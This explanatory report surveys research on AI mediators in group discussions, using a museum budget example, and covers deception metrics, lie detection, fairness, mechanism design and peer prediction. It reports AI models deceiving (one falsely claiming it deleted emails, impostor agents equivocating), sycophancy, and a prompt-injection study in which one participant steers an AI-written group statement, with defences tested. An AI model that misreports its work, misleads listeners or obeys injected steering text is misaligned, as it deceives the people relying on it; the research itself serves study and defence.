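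Another approach is to look at what a conversation does to the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment. It starts with a list of relevant facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. A language model estimates the listener's belief about each fact before and after the conversation. The distance D from the truth is the sum of the differences between the beliefs and the facts, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent:

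belief misalignment = (D after − D before) / n

Suppose the exhibitions agent sends the education agent two messages about the lighting.

| Claim | Truth | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest quote is $60,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The old lights are failing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A grant could pay part of the cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The education agent was wrong about one claim before the messages and two afterwards, so the score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. A positive score means the listener moved away from the truth overall. In one of the paper's examples, an honest house seller corrected both of a buyer's mistakes in three messages, for a score of (0 − 2) / 3, or about −0.67.

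The measure can detect deception that contains no false statement. In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" without answering the question, and the customer ends up believing it has one.

Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive the speakers were in a total of 60 AI-written dialogues. Of the five measures tested, belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.79. The next highest, at 0.74, was how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction. With only 60 dialogues, the gap between these two could easily be chance. The correlation was 0.67 for the number of messages that a judge model considered deceptive and 0.61 for the number of false statements.

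The main problem for a mediator is that someone has to supply the true facts. A mediator that already had the $40,000 quote could catch the lie about the price without estimating anyone's beliefs. The formula also lets helpful information cancel out deception. In the lighting example, the true statement about the old lights offset one of the two false beliefs. If the agent had corrected one more mistake, its score would have been zero, even though the false quote might decide the budget. The score also doesn't rise when a speaker deliberately maintains a false belief that the listener already had.

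Vague language is a particular problem when AI agents talk in groups. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with four to eight AI players. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship. A few are impostors who secretly kill crewmates, then join the discussions about whom to eject.

The researchers used Gemini to classify deceptive statements. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads while remaining technically true. It labelled 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment, and the rest were unclassified. A typical equivocation was "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but it had no reliable link to winning.

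The figure for concealment may be too low, because a single statement rarely shows what its speaker has left out. All the players ran on Llama 3.2, an old model, so newer agents might deceive differently. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, false claims made up at least three-quarters of the classified cases for seven of the eight models that deceived at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails when it had deleted none. The models and labelling methods differed, but the situation probably mattered too. An agent reporting on a task has to say whether it finished, whereas a player in a group discussion can stay vague.

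A mediator could make it harder to be vague by asking each player which room they were in when the victim died. An impostor would then have to give an answer that others could check, or visibly avoid the question. But a crewmate who saw nothing might also be vague.

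## What happens to a conversation when the mediator filters it?

A mediator that suspects a vague participant can respond mildly by asking for a specific answer. It could also warn the other participants, rewrite the message or remove it. Suppose it suspects that the museum's head of exhibitions invented her $60,000 lighting quote.

| Response | Who learns of the suspicion | Cost if she was telling the truth |
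|---|---|---|
| Private warning: the mediator tells each colleague separately that the figure may be unreliable | Her colleagues, but not her | They trust her less, and she can't defend herself |
| Clarifying question: the mediator asks her in the shared channel to attach the quote | Everyone | She spends a minute finding it and may feel accused |
| Rewrite: "the cheapest quote was $60,000" becomes "exhibitions expects to pay about $60,000" | Perhaps only her, if she notices the change | Her colleagues read a weaker claim than the one she made |
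| Removal: nobody else receives the message | Possibly nobody | The group decides without a true figure, and nobody knows to correct the mistake |

The mediator could reduce most of these problems by speaking to her first. It could ask for the quote privately, warn her that colleagues may question the figure, or propose the rewrite and let her refuse it. But this also warns a liar and gives them time to prepare a better story.

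### Suggested rewording

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested rewriting that left senders in control. They recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who disagreed about gun regulation for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3. At every other turn, the assistant intercepted their message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The sender could accept or edit a suggestion, or send the original. Senders accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

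The partners benefited most. When the other person had received at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the assistant. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' views, or about 6 points in full-length chats. The people who received suggestions didn't rate the conversation any higher, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's views about gun policy. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

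This assistant improved the tone of a conversation without changing its topics, but it offered rewordings regardless of what a message said, not in response to suspicions. If suggestions appeared only when the mediator suspected bad faith, each one would be an accusation, and participants might accept fewer of them.

### Does rewriting hide useful cues?

The accepted rewordings contained more positive emotion, hedging, agreement and acknowledgement than the originals. Readers may use such language to judge whether someone is cooperating in good faith. If software supplies that language, readers can learn less about the author from it.

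Whenever a mediator makes hostile and cooperative people sound more alike, a polite message becomes weaker evidence that its author is cooperative. As an invented example, suppose that half of all participants are hostile, and that 80% of cooperative participants and 40% of hostile ones write politely without help. A polite message then raises the probability that its author is cooperative from 50% to 67%. If the mediator offers a polite version of every rude message, and authors accept two-thirds of these offers, 93% of cooperative participants and 80% of hostile ones will send polite messages. A polite message would then raise the probability to only 54%.

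Researchers have tested part of this concern. Pfründer and colleagues found that AI rewording can remove the cues a trained lie classifier relies on, but that experiment didn't test human readers. Argyle and colleagues measured how well understood the partners felt, which doesn't show whether they became worse at judging the author's intentions.

Rewriting messages may remove little evidence of lying, since wording is a weak guide to it. It may also change the writer's intentions. In Argyle's experiment, the people who wrote the messages became more respectful of their opponents, perhaps because they had practised writing respectfully.

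Rewriting evasive language seems riskier. Suppose the head of education asks whether exhibitions got more than one quote, and her colleague in exhibitions replies, "We looked at a range of options." A mediator that rewrote this as "Yes, we got several quotes" would be making a claim that the colleague had carefully avoided. If the claim were false, she could truthfully say that she never wrote it. Rewriting would also hide evasion, one of the few kinds of concealment that a trained model recognised with high precision in the research on omission described earlier. The mediator would do better to leave her words alone and repeat the question.

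### Facilitation can change the decision

A mediator can influence the result without altering anyone's message. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three considered three charities at a time. Each member proposed a split, discussed it with the others for five minutes, and then proposed a final split. The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator.

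Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but there was little room for improvement because most groups already agreed closely after talking. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members didn't contribute more equally with one. Groups wrote about 14 messages per discussion with a facilitator and 15 without. In the first experiment, the facilitator based on GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three people combined.

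The facilitators also shifted some of the money. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with a facilitator that looked for common failures of discussion, such as agreeing too early, and 3.8 points lower with one that mainly summarised. A 5.5-point shift would move $11,000 of the museum's $200,000 surplus. The transcripts suggest that this happened because facilitators often repeated people's proposed splits, including unusual ones, which made them more prominent. The analysis was exploratory, and comparing many charities makes chance differences more likely, but these two differences were highly statistically significant.

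So a mediator that never flags anyone can still give some contributions more weight than others. A mediator that also judged honesty could influence the result in a second way, and participants might have trouble telling the two apart.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so groups could reliably identify the best candidate only by pooling their information. A facilitator based on GPT-5 read the chat but could not see the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus.

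All three members chose the correct candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of groups with one. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. With only 46 groups in each condition, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Facilitation probably helped more here than in the charity experiment because there was a correct answer and members had facts that the others lacked. The same can happen in a budget meeting, where some members may not know that the two partner schools have closed.

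Participants rated the facilitator significantly worse on seven of eight questions when it messaged people privately, and some disliked that it gave different messages to different members. These messages were harmless prompts and summaries. A private message questioning a colleague's honesty would give people much more reason to worry about what the mediator was telling everyone else.

The experiment provides little evidence about how facilitation works when someone wants to mislead the group. Members earned a bonus only if all of them chose the best candidate, so nobody had a reason to deceive the others.

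### What people do with lie-detection advice

A warning leaves the decision to people, which seems safer than letting the mediator delete a message. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use such advice. In the study, 2,040 people each read one statement about someone's weekend plans and decided whether to accuse the writer of lying. The readers knew that half of the statements were lies. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

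The researchers trained a text classifier that correctly identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements. Some readers were never told about the classifier, some automatically saw its prediction, and others could buy the prediction for five pence. The results below are derived from the published figures.

| Readers | All authors accused | Liars accused | Honest authors accused | Correct judgements |
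|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Advice shown automatically | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Advice available on request | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

Showing everyone the advice more than doubled the share of liars accused, with almost no increase in false accusations. Making the advice optional also doubled that share, but it led to more false accusations against honest authors. Chance may explain part of the difference between 24% and 31%, but the readers' behaviour suggests another reason.

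About a third of readers bought the classifier's advice when they could. When it labelled a statement a lie, 85% of these buyers accused the author. Among readers who saw the same label without asking for it, only 40% did. Because the buyers usually followed the classifier, they repeated most of its many mistakes. They did not seem much more suspicious to begin with. When the researchers took requests but withheld the advice, people who had asked for it made accusations only slightly more often than those who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

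A mediator with a "check this message" button might have the same problem. Most participants would ignore the button, and the few who used it might treat a weak prediction as proof. Automatic warnings avoid this, but their effect will depend on whether people see them before the message, as it did on *Golden Balls*.

People can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 true and false statements about people's plans. Their classifier was 69% accurate on its own. When human judges saw its prediction and could freely overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance. When judges could move its score by no more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, they made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that the judges were too inclined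 to believe what they read.

A more accurate detector might not solve this. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI model. Some saw a version set up to be right 89% of the time. Its verdicts alone had an AUC of 0.90, but the judgements of people who had seen them had an AUC of 0.76. People departed further from the model's verdict when it called a statement a lie than when it called one true, and they resisted confident accusations the most.

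Human review could still be useful where lies are less common than in these experiments. Half of the statements were lies, so readers' reluctance to accuse people caused many errors. It would cause far fewer where lies are rare. If only 5% of statements were lies and the error rates stayed the same, von Schenk's readers with automatic advice would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 54% for the classifier alone, and would make far fewer false accusations.

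The judges also had only a statement and a verdict to read, and could not question the author or investigate further. A museum colleague warned about the lighting quote, by contrast, could ring the supplier. Human review is most useful when the reviewer can get evidence that the detector doesn't have.

### Whom do people wrongly suspect?

Some people are more likely than others to be falsely accused of deception. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021), researchers filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults as they truthfully denied taking $20 from an envelope. Each viewer watched one video and rated how deceptive the person seemed on a scale from 2 to 12. The autistic speakers' average rating was 0.86 points higher than that of the non-autistic speakers.

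The researchers had expected viewers to react to behaviours such as avoiding eye contact, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on the behaviours measured, and those behaviours didn't explain the gap. When the researchers asked viewers to rate the same person again, this time assuming the person was autistic, the gap shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. That is encouraging, but disclosure is a poor remedy for a mediated meeting because nobody should have to reveal a diagnosis to be believed.

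A mediator that reads only text could still treat autistic participants unfairly, even though it would not see their faces. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* cites research in which autistic adults gave less detailed accounts of events than other adults, although findings differ. Since a lack of detail is one of the better-documented cues to lying, a detector that relied on it might flag honest autistic participants more often.

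People who speak a second language face a similar problem. Raver, Lindholm and colleagues (2023), in *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews*, showed 121 people in Sweden a short film of a staged stabbing, then interviewed them about it, randomly assigning them to answer in Swedish or English. In one part of the interview, 68% of the details given in Swedish were correct, compared with 70% in English. Yet observers who watched a selection of the recordings found the witnesses who spoke English less credible.

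Observers who found the witnesses less credible may have doubted their memories rather than their honesty. But *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* describes an emerging pattern in which people tend to judge second-language speakers as liars and native speakers as truthful. Results are mixed on whether people judge second-language speakers less accurately.

All of this evidence concerns human judgements, mostly of people speaking, so it doesn't show how often a text detector would make the same mistakes. But a detector trained on human impressions of honesty could easily learn those mistakes, and even one trained on reliable labels could wrongly treat unusual phrasing as a sign of lying.

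Small differences in error rates would also add up over many messages. Suppose a detector falsely flags 1% of honest messages from four colleagues and 3% of those from a fifth, who writes in her second language. If each sends 40 messages and the errors are independent, each of the four has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, and the fifth has a 70% chance. The average rate of false flags would be only 1.4%, so a designer who checked only the average could miss the problem. Even polite requests for evidence become a burden when the same person keeps receiving them. The mediator could reduce this unfairness by asking every department head for the same documents.

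### Can participants tell what the mediator changed?

A participant can notice that the mediator has altered her message if she sees the version her colleagues received. Her colleagues don't have the original to compare it with, and silent removal is even harder for them to notice.

Participants' sense that the process is fair isn't a reliable check either. Parisi's participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the allocations. Although they could see every message, they couldn't know what their group would have decided without the facilitator.

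A designer might hide the mediator's role for fear that people will ignore an AI. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) suggests that this fear may be exaggerated, since its bot still broadened the discussion when participants knew it was an AI. But telling people that an AI is present doesn't tell them what it has done. An "edited by the mediator" label on the lighting message would be more useful, because the head of exhibitions' colleagues could then ask her what she had originally written.

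A log would go further by recording the original message, the change and the reason for it. The head of exhibitions could use the log to challenge a mistake, and an independent reviewer could see whether the mediator kept changing the same person's messages. The log would not show which lies the mediator had missed, so the reviewer would also have to check some unchanged messages.

An open log would expose authors to public accusations such as "removed: probable lie", and dishonest participants would gradually learn from it what the mediator looks for. The museum could let everyone see that the mediator had changed or removed a message, but show the original text and the reason only to the message's author and the reviewer. In a group of four, colleagues might still guess who the author was, but they would at least know that the discussion was incomplete.

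### Participants can steer the mediator

Participants can also try to manipulate the mediator. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one participant could steer an AI-written group statement through the text they submitted. The researchers took real opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments and replaced one opinion in a group with text designed to influence the model. Three small language models then wrote group statements from the original and altered sets.

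The steering text often changed whether the statement supported the policy, opposed it or was ambiguous. The effect was largest when supporters and opponents were evenly balanced, and much smaller when the group leaned strongly one way. Some change in balanced groups may be legitimate, because swapping one sincere opinion for another could also change the result. But all three models were vulnerable, and a dishonest participant has most to gain when a decision is close.

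The models were unreliable even without interference. Between 56% and 63% of their original statements did not match the group's average position, so the researchers left these out of the main test. The measure is strict, since a balanced statement counts as wrong for a group that leans only slightly to one side. Larger models might do better both with and without interference.

Gudiño and colleagues then combined three defences. A detector looked for steering text and replaced it with a note that an opinion had been deleted. It caught 99.3% of the steering texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions. The second defence reduced each opinion to a position and a list of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the model to follow the group's overall position.

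When a group leaned for or against the policy, the defences together stopped all attempts to push it towards the opposite position. These had been the most damaging attacks on such groups. Most of the improvement came from the training. The first two steps alone had inconsistent results, and sometimes did worse than no defence when a group was almost evenly split. Even the full system often turned a balanced group's ambiguous position into clear support or opposition.

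The defences also changed some results when nobody was attacking. This happened in fewer than 20% of cases at most levels of support, but in roughly 55% to 80% of cases at one closely contested level. The researchers warn that attackers who know about a detector may write text that evades it, so the 99.3% may not last.

The first two defences also work by removing or rewriting text, so a mistake could erase an honest participant's opinion or her reasons for it. They target only text meant to control the model, which wouldn't include a well-written opinion that the head of marketing submitted but didn't hold.

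## Can a mediator make honesty pay instead of detecting lies?

People who submit opinions they don't hold usually expect to gain by it. If a mediator could remove that gain, it would have less need to judge anyone's sincerity. Economists call this mechanism design, choosing the rules of a procedure so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result.

### Myerson's mediator

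In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) imagines a trustworthy mediator who hears from each person in private and then recommends what each should do. People may lie to the mediator or ignore its advice. The mediator's plan is "incentive compatible" if each person does best by being honest and following the advice, as long as the others do the same.

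In Myerson's simplest example, a seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to the only buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two values.

| Split-the-difference plan | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
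|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $80 | No sale | Sale at $90 |
| Seller reports $0 | Sale at $10 | Sale at $50 |

This rewards lying, even though it looks fair. Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer is honest. If the seller is honest too, he gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he gets nothing half the time and $90 the other half, an average of $45. The buyer has a similar reason to understate her value.

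If both sides give in to this temptation, they miss good deals. In one stable pattern of behaviour that Myerson describes, each eager trader lies 60% of the time, and the pair miss a worthwhile sale in 39% of all cases.

Myerson's remedy is to penalize claims of reluctance. When exactly one side reports being reluctant to trade, the mediator allows the sale only five times in six and sets a price that gives the reluctant side no profit.

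| Incentive-compatible plan | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $80 | No sale | 5/6 chance of a sale at $80 |
| Seller reports $0 | 5/6 chance of a sale at $20 | Sale at $50 |

An honest seller with a value of $0 now expects ½ × 5/6 × $20 + ½ × $50, or $33.33. If he lies, he expects ½ × 5/6 × $80, which is also $33.33. He no longer gains by lying, so honesty is a stable choice for both sides. But as a result, the pair miss a worthwhile sale in one case out of 12.

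No cleverer procedure could miss fewer, because of the revelation principle. It holds that any result people can reach by acting in their own interest, including by lying, can also be reached through a procedure that makes honesty their best strategy. Suppose everyone lies skilfully under some procedure. A mediator could instead ask for the truth, work out the lies each person would have told, and deliver the result those lies would have produced. Nobody has a reason to lie to this mediator, because it already gives them the result their best lies would have brought. The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*.

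Honesty still has a cost under the principle, and Myerson's plan depends on both sides reporting separately. If the seller heard the buyer report $100 before answering, he could claim $80 and expect about $67 instead of $50. The museum's shared channel would create this problem.

The plan also depends on what each side believes about the other. If the seller thought the buyer had a 70% chance of valuing the object at $100, he would expect to make $40 by being honest and about $47 by lying. A mediator that misjudged those beliefs would inadvertently restore the incentive to lie.

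Finally, the mediator has to block some sales that it knows would benefit both sides. If an AI mediator gave way when the disappointed buyer and seller asked it to reconsider, people would soon learn to claim reluctance again.

### Voting rules that reward lying

Many group decisions are votes rather than sales, and the limits are stricter for votes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) restates the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: under any voting rule that involves no chance, has at least three possible winners, and doesn't simply follow one person's wishes, there is some situation in which a voter gets a better result by misreporting her preferences.

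Suppose the museum can fund only one project, and its four department heads rank the candidates. The mediator uses the Borda rule, awarding three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third.

| Department head | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibitions | Lighting | Roof | Advertising | School visits |
| Education | School visits | Roof | Advertising | Lighting |
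| Marketing | Advertising | Lighting | Roof | School visits |
| Conservation | Roof | Lighting | School visits | Advertising |

The roof wins with eight points and the lighting comes second with seven. But if the head of exhibitions pretends that the roof is her last choice and moves the other two projects up, the roof drops to six points. The lighting still has seven and wins.

Rankings do prevent the cruder trick of exaggerating the strength of a preference. If the mediator added up ratings out of 100, the head of exhibitions could give the lighting 100 and the roof zero, even if she liked them almost equally. A ranking would show only that she put the lighting first and the roof second. Tessler and colleagues, whose Habermas Machine combines predicted rankings, similarly warn that a system that compared the strength of people's preferences might be more vulnerable to participants who dramatically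 overstate their likes and dislikes.

Rankings can't prevent a voter from submitting a false order. The theorem also applies to the Schulze method that the Habermas Machine uses, as long as a fixed rule breaks ties. In practice, a voter needs a fair idea of how the others will vote to benefit from a false ranking. If advertising were more popular than the head of exhibitions thought, her false ranking could cause it to get the money.

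Some narrower questions can be settled by a rule that gives no one a reason to lie. Suppose the four heads and the director are deciding how much to spend on lighting, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. Their figures are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $60,000. If the mediator takes the average, $34,000, the person who wants $60,000 can raise the result to $62,000 by claiming to want $200,000. If the mediator takes the median, or middle figure, exaggerating leaves the result at $30,000. She could change it only by naming a figure below $30,000, which would move the result further from what she wants.

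This solution may fail if each group of participants speaks through a representative, such as an AI agent. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies representatives who can alter the reports they pass on. Even with one person, one representative and two options, neither always does best by being honest. If the person reports the opposite of what she wants, a loyal representative should reverse her report, and if he reverses reports, she should lie to him.

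Babaioff and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee, in which each does best by being honest if the other is honest. One rule that meets it takes the median of each group's figures, then the median of those medians, giving larger groups more weight. People's total distance from the result can be up to three times the minimum possible, and no rule without randomness can guarantee much better.

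### Do language models misreport when it pays?

Rules that reward honesty in theory might not produce it in practice, because participants have to understand the rules or behave as if they did. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested this by giving GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of preferences and having them apply for jobs, schools or nursery places. Each market had five applicants and five places.

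Under a rule called deferred acceptance, each school keeps its best applicants so far, but no acceptance is final until the end. An applicant therefore loses nothing by applying to her real favourite first. Under the Boston rule, acceptances are final immediately. If an applicant's first choice is a popular school that rejects her, her second choice may already be full, so she may do better to hide her real favourite.

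The models mostly responded to this difference. They reported their preferences truthfully nearly 100% of the time both under deferred acceptance and when applicants chose in a random order, but often misreported them under the Boston rule. Nobody had told them which rules made honesty the best strategy. People seem to find this harder, since a review cited in the paper put human honesty under deferred acceptance at 30% to 70%.

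But the models didn't consistently recognise when honesty was best. Under top trading cycles, a rule in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, an applicant can never gain by lying, but Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. The models were also slightly less truthful when the market involved jobs rather than schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was the same.

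Both models are now old, and GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off. A stronger model might make fewer misreports that gain it nothing and more that benefit it.

There is less evidence about voting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test with 600 small elections, and in half of them the model can gain by misreporting. A program checks every possible ballot, so the test can distinguish a model that votes honestly from one that tries to cheat and miscalculates. The paper reports baselines but no results from language models. A random ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections where misreporting can help, so a model would have to beat that figure to show skill at strategic voting.

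AI agents may also undermine rules that use payments to encourage honesty. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG, a general family of such rules, can fail for language models because their preferences may change with the prompt. It offers a proof that some set of prompts will always make honest reporting the worse choice.

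That is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often it would occur. The museum could reduce the problem by treating each owner's written instructions as the true preferences, but it would then have to check that the agent had followed them.

### Why adding a mediator may change nothing

An AI mediator that only carries messages may have no effect on honesty. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, make this argument about mediators between countries on the brink of war.

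Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and the first would have a 40% chance of winning a war over it. Fighting would cost the first country the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. It would cost the second either 10% or 50%, and only the second knows which. The first country makes a single demand, and the second accepts it or fights.

If war would do the second country little harm, it will fight unless it keeps at least 50% of the territory. If war would do it great harm, it will settle for 10%. The first country could demand 50% without risking war. If it demands 90%, it has an even chance of getting that or ending up in a war, which is worth as much to it as 30% of the territory. That averages 60%, so it demands 90% and accepts a 50% risk of war.

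The two countries could avoid war if the second could prove that war would do it little harm. But a country that dreads war would make the same claim to keep half of the territory instead of a tenth, so the claim is cheap talk and the first country learns nothing from it.

A mediator who asks the second country in private runs into the same problem. The country still has the same reason to lie if the mediator would pass its answer on, and if the mediator would keep the answer secret, telling the truth is safe but changes nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a broad class of such disputes, a mediator can't achieve any result that the two sides couldn't reach by talking directly.

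The proof assumes that each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, that either side can reject any settlement, and that the mediator has no independent information and no power to change the rules or enforce a deal. It is therefore consistent with Myerson's result, in which the mediator sets the terms and can refuse to recommend a sale. Fey and Ramsay also mention related work with different results when the secret is a country's chance of winning. They reanalysed historical data on international disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

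Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle diplomacy*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by dropping another assumption, that the parties fully know from the start what a settlement is worth to them. The mediator meets each party privately, helps them gradually work out that value, and proposes terms along the way. This always allows the parties to reach an efficient settlement, which a mediator who acts only once cannot guarantee.

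Fey and Ramsay's result is a reason for the museum to give the mediator information from outside the conversation. They describe how the US envoy Robert Gates shared American intelligence and war-game results with India and Pakistan during a crisis in 1990. The museum might similarly give the mediator access to its accounts and its suppliers' quotes, so that the mediator could do more than repeat what the head of exhibitions chose to tell it.

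### Settle first, confide later

The timing of a question can also make honesty safer. In Yang and Nyarko's web-domain experiment, run in January 2026, the language model (GPT-4.1) interviewed the buyer and seller only after they had agreed on a deal. The researchers call the model an Information Fiduciary because each side can trust it not to use their information against them. Its proposal replaced the original deal only if both sides accepted.

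The order matters because a secret loses much of its bargaining value once the price is settled. A buyer with a deadline can then reveal it, because the seller can no longer hold out for more money, and the seller can admit that he would also like to finish quickly. If the new proposal is bad for the buyer, she can reject it and keep the original deal.

Yang and Nyarko cite a similar pattern in an experiment with procurement auctions. Suppliers knew which location the buyer would prefer for a project. Before the auction, when revealing it could drive down the price, 42% of bidders recommended that location. After the auction, 94% of winning suppliers did.

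Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the groups with the model rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the groups without it, a difference of 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). The groups with the model also rated the agreement as fairer.

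The model mostly added practical details. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any terms besides the price, while all the proposals did. Seventy of the proposals covered payment or the closing date, and 65 covered how to transfer the domain.

Earlier attempts to improve finished deals with software were much less successful. In the largest that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Those systems relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and made the pairs bargain again. A language model can ask what people want now and draft the new terms itself. But the results aren't directly comparable, because the older research used a points system to measure whether deals improved, while Yang and Nyarko measured acceptance and satisfaction.

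The experiment is weak evidence about honesty. It used one fictional sale with a bonus of at most $3, and the researchers told participants they were not competing with each other for it. People without the model had no similar interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that a deal was good for both sides. The researchers also did not measure whether people told the model the truth. A follow-up could do so by comparing the interviews with the confidential instructions each participant received.

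People still have reasons to lie after a deal. A seller who would happily close early could pretend closing early is inconvenient and ask for something in return. People who expect to negotiate again may also hesitate to reveal how they bargain.

More importantly, the procedure protects any gains from earlier lies. The head of exhibitions, who pretended to care most about gallery hours, ended up with 79 points to education's 50. No new division of the hours and money could help education without hurting her, so she would veto any correction. Settling first makes it safer to be honest about what remains, but it doesn't help the person she has already misled.

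### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

Another approach is to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. Peer prediction does this by comparing people's answers with one another. In a simple version, a person earns more if her answer helps predict what someone else will say about the same thing. If two people inspect the same roof, an honest report from one should make the other's report easier to predict, while a made-up report usually won't.

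Rewarding plain agreement would be a mistake, because anyone with an unusual opinion would do better to hide it. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) offers a way round this. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

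The average here is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose the museum asks many staff whether budget decisions are fair, and everyone knows that the share who think the decisions are unfair is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. Someone who thinks they are unfair will reasonably suspect that many colleagues agree, and will predict that 50% will answer "unfair". Someone who thinks they are fair will predict 33%.

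If everyone is honest, the scores are as follows.

| | 60% think decisions are unfair | 20% think decisions are unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for "unfair" | 43% | 36% |
| Score for answering "unfair" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Average prediction for "fair" | 56% | 63% |
| Score for answering "fair" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

Someone who thinks decisions are unfair gives the first column a 75% chance of being right, so she expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, from an honest answer and about −0.19 from a lie. Someone who thinks decisions are fair gives the first column a one in three chance, so he expects about +0.05 from honesty and −0.28 from lying. Both expect to do better by answering honestly, although the museum never learns what any one person really thinks.

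*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's method to train language models not to tell people what they want to hear. It also notes that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each opinion is, so their own opinion tells them nothing new, or when people give the same answer for different reasons.

Participants could also agree on an answer in advance. If all the staff said "fair" but kept making their honest predictions in the second column, each would get about +0.46 from the formula above, more than they would get for an honest answer in either column. They would lose points for bad predictions, which could cancel the gain if that part of the score had enough weight. The paper on sycophancy describes a group of model responses that converged on one answer while the predictions did not, and so received a generous score.

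Most contributions to a discussion are free text, which simple scoring formulas can't handle. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a language model to predict one reviewer's text from another's. They prove that honest, careful reviewing is close to the best strategy if other reviewers do the same and the model's predictions are accurate enough. One of their two methods penalised AI-written reviews more effectively than the other.

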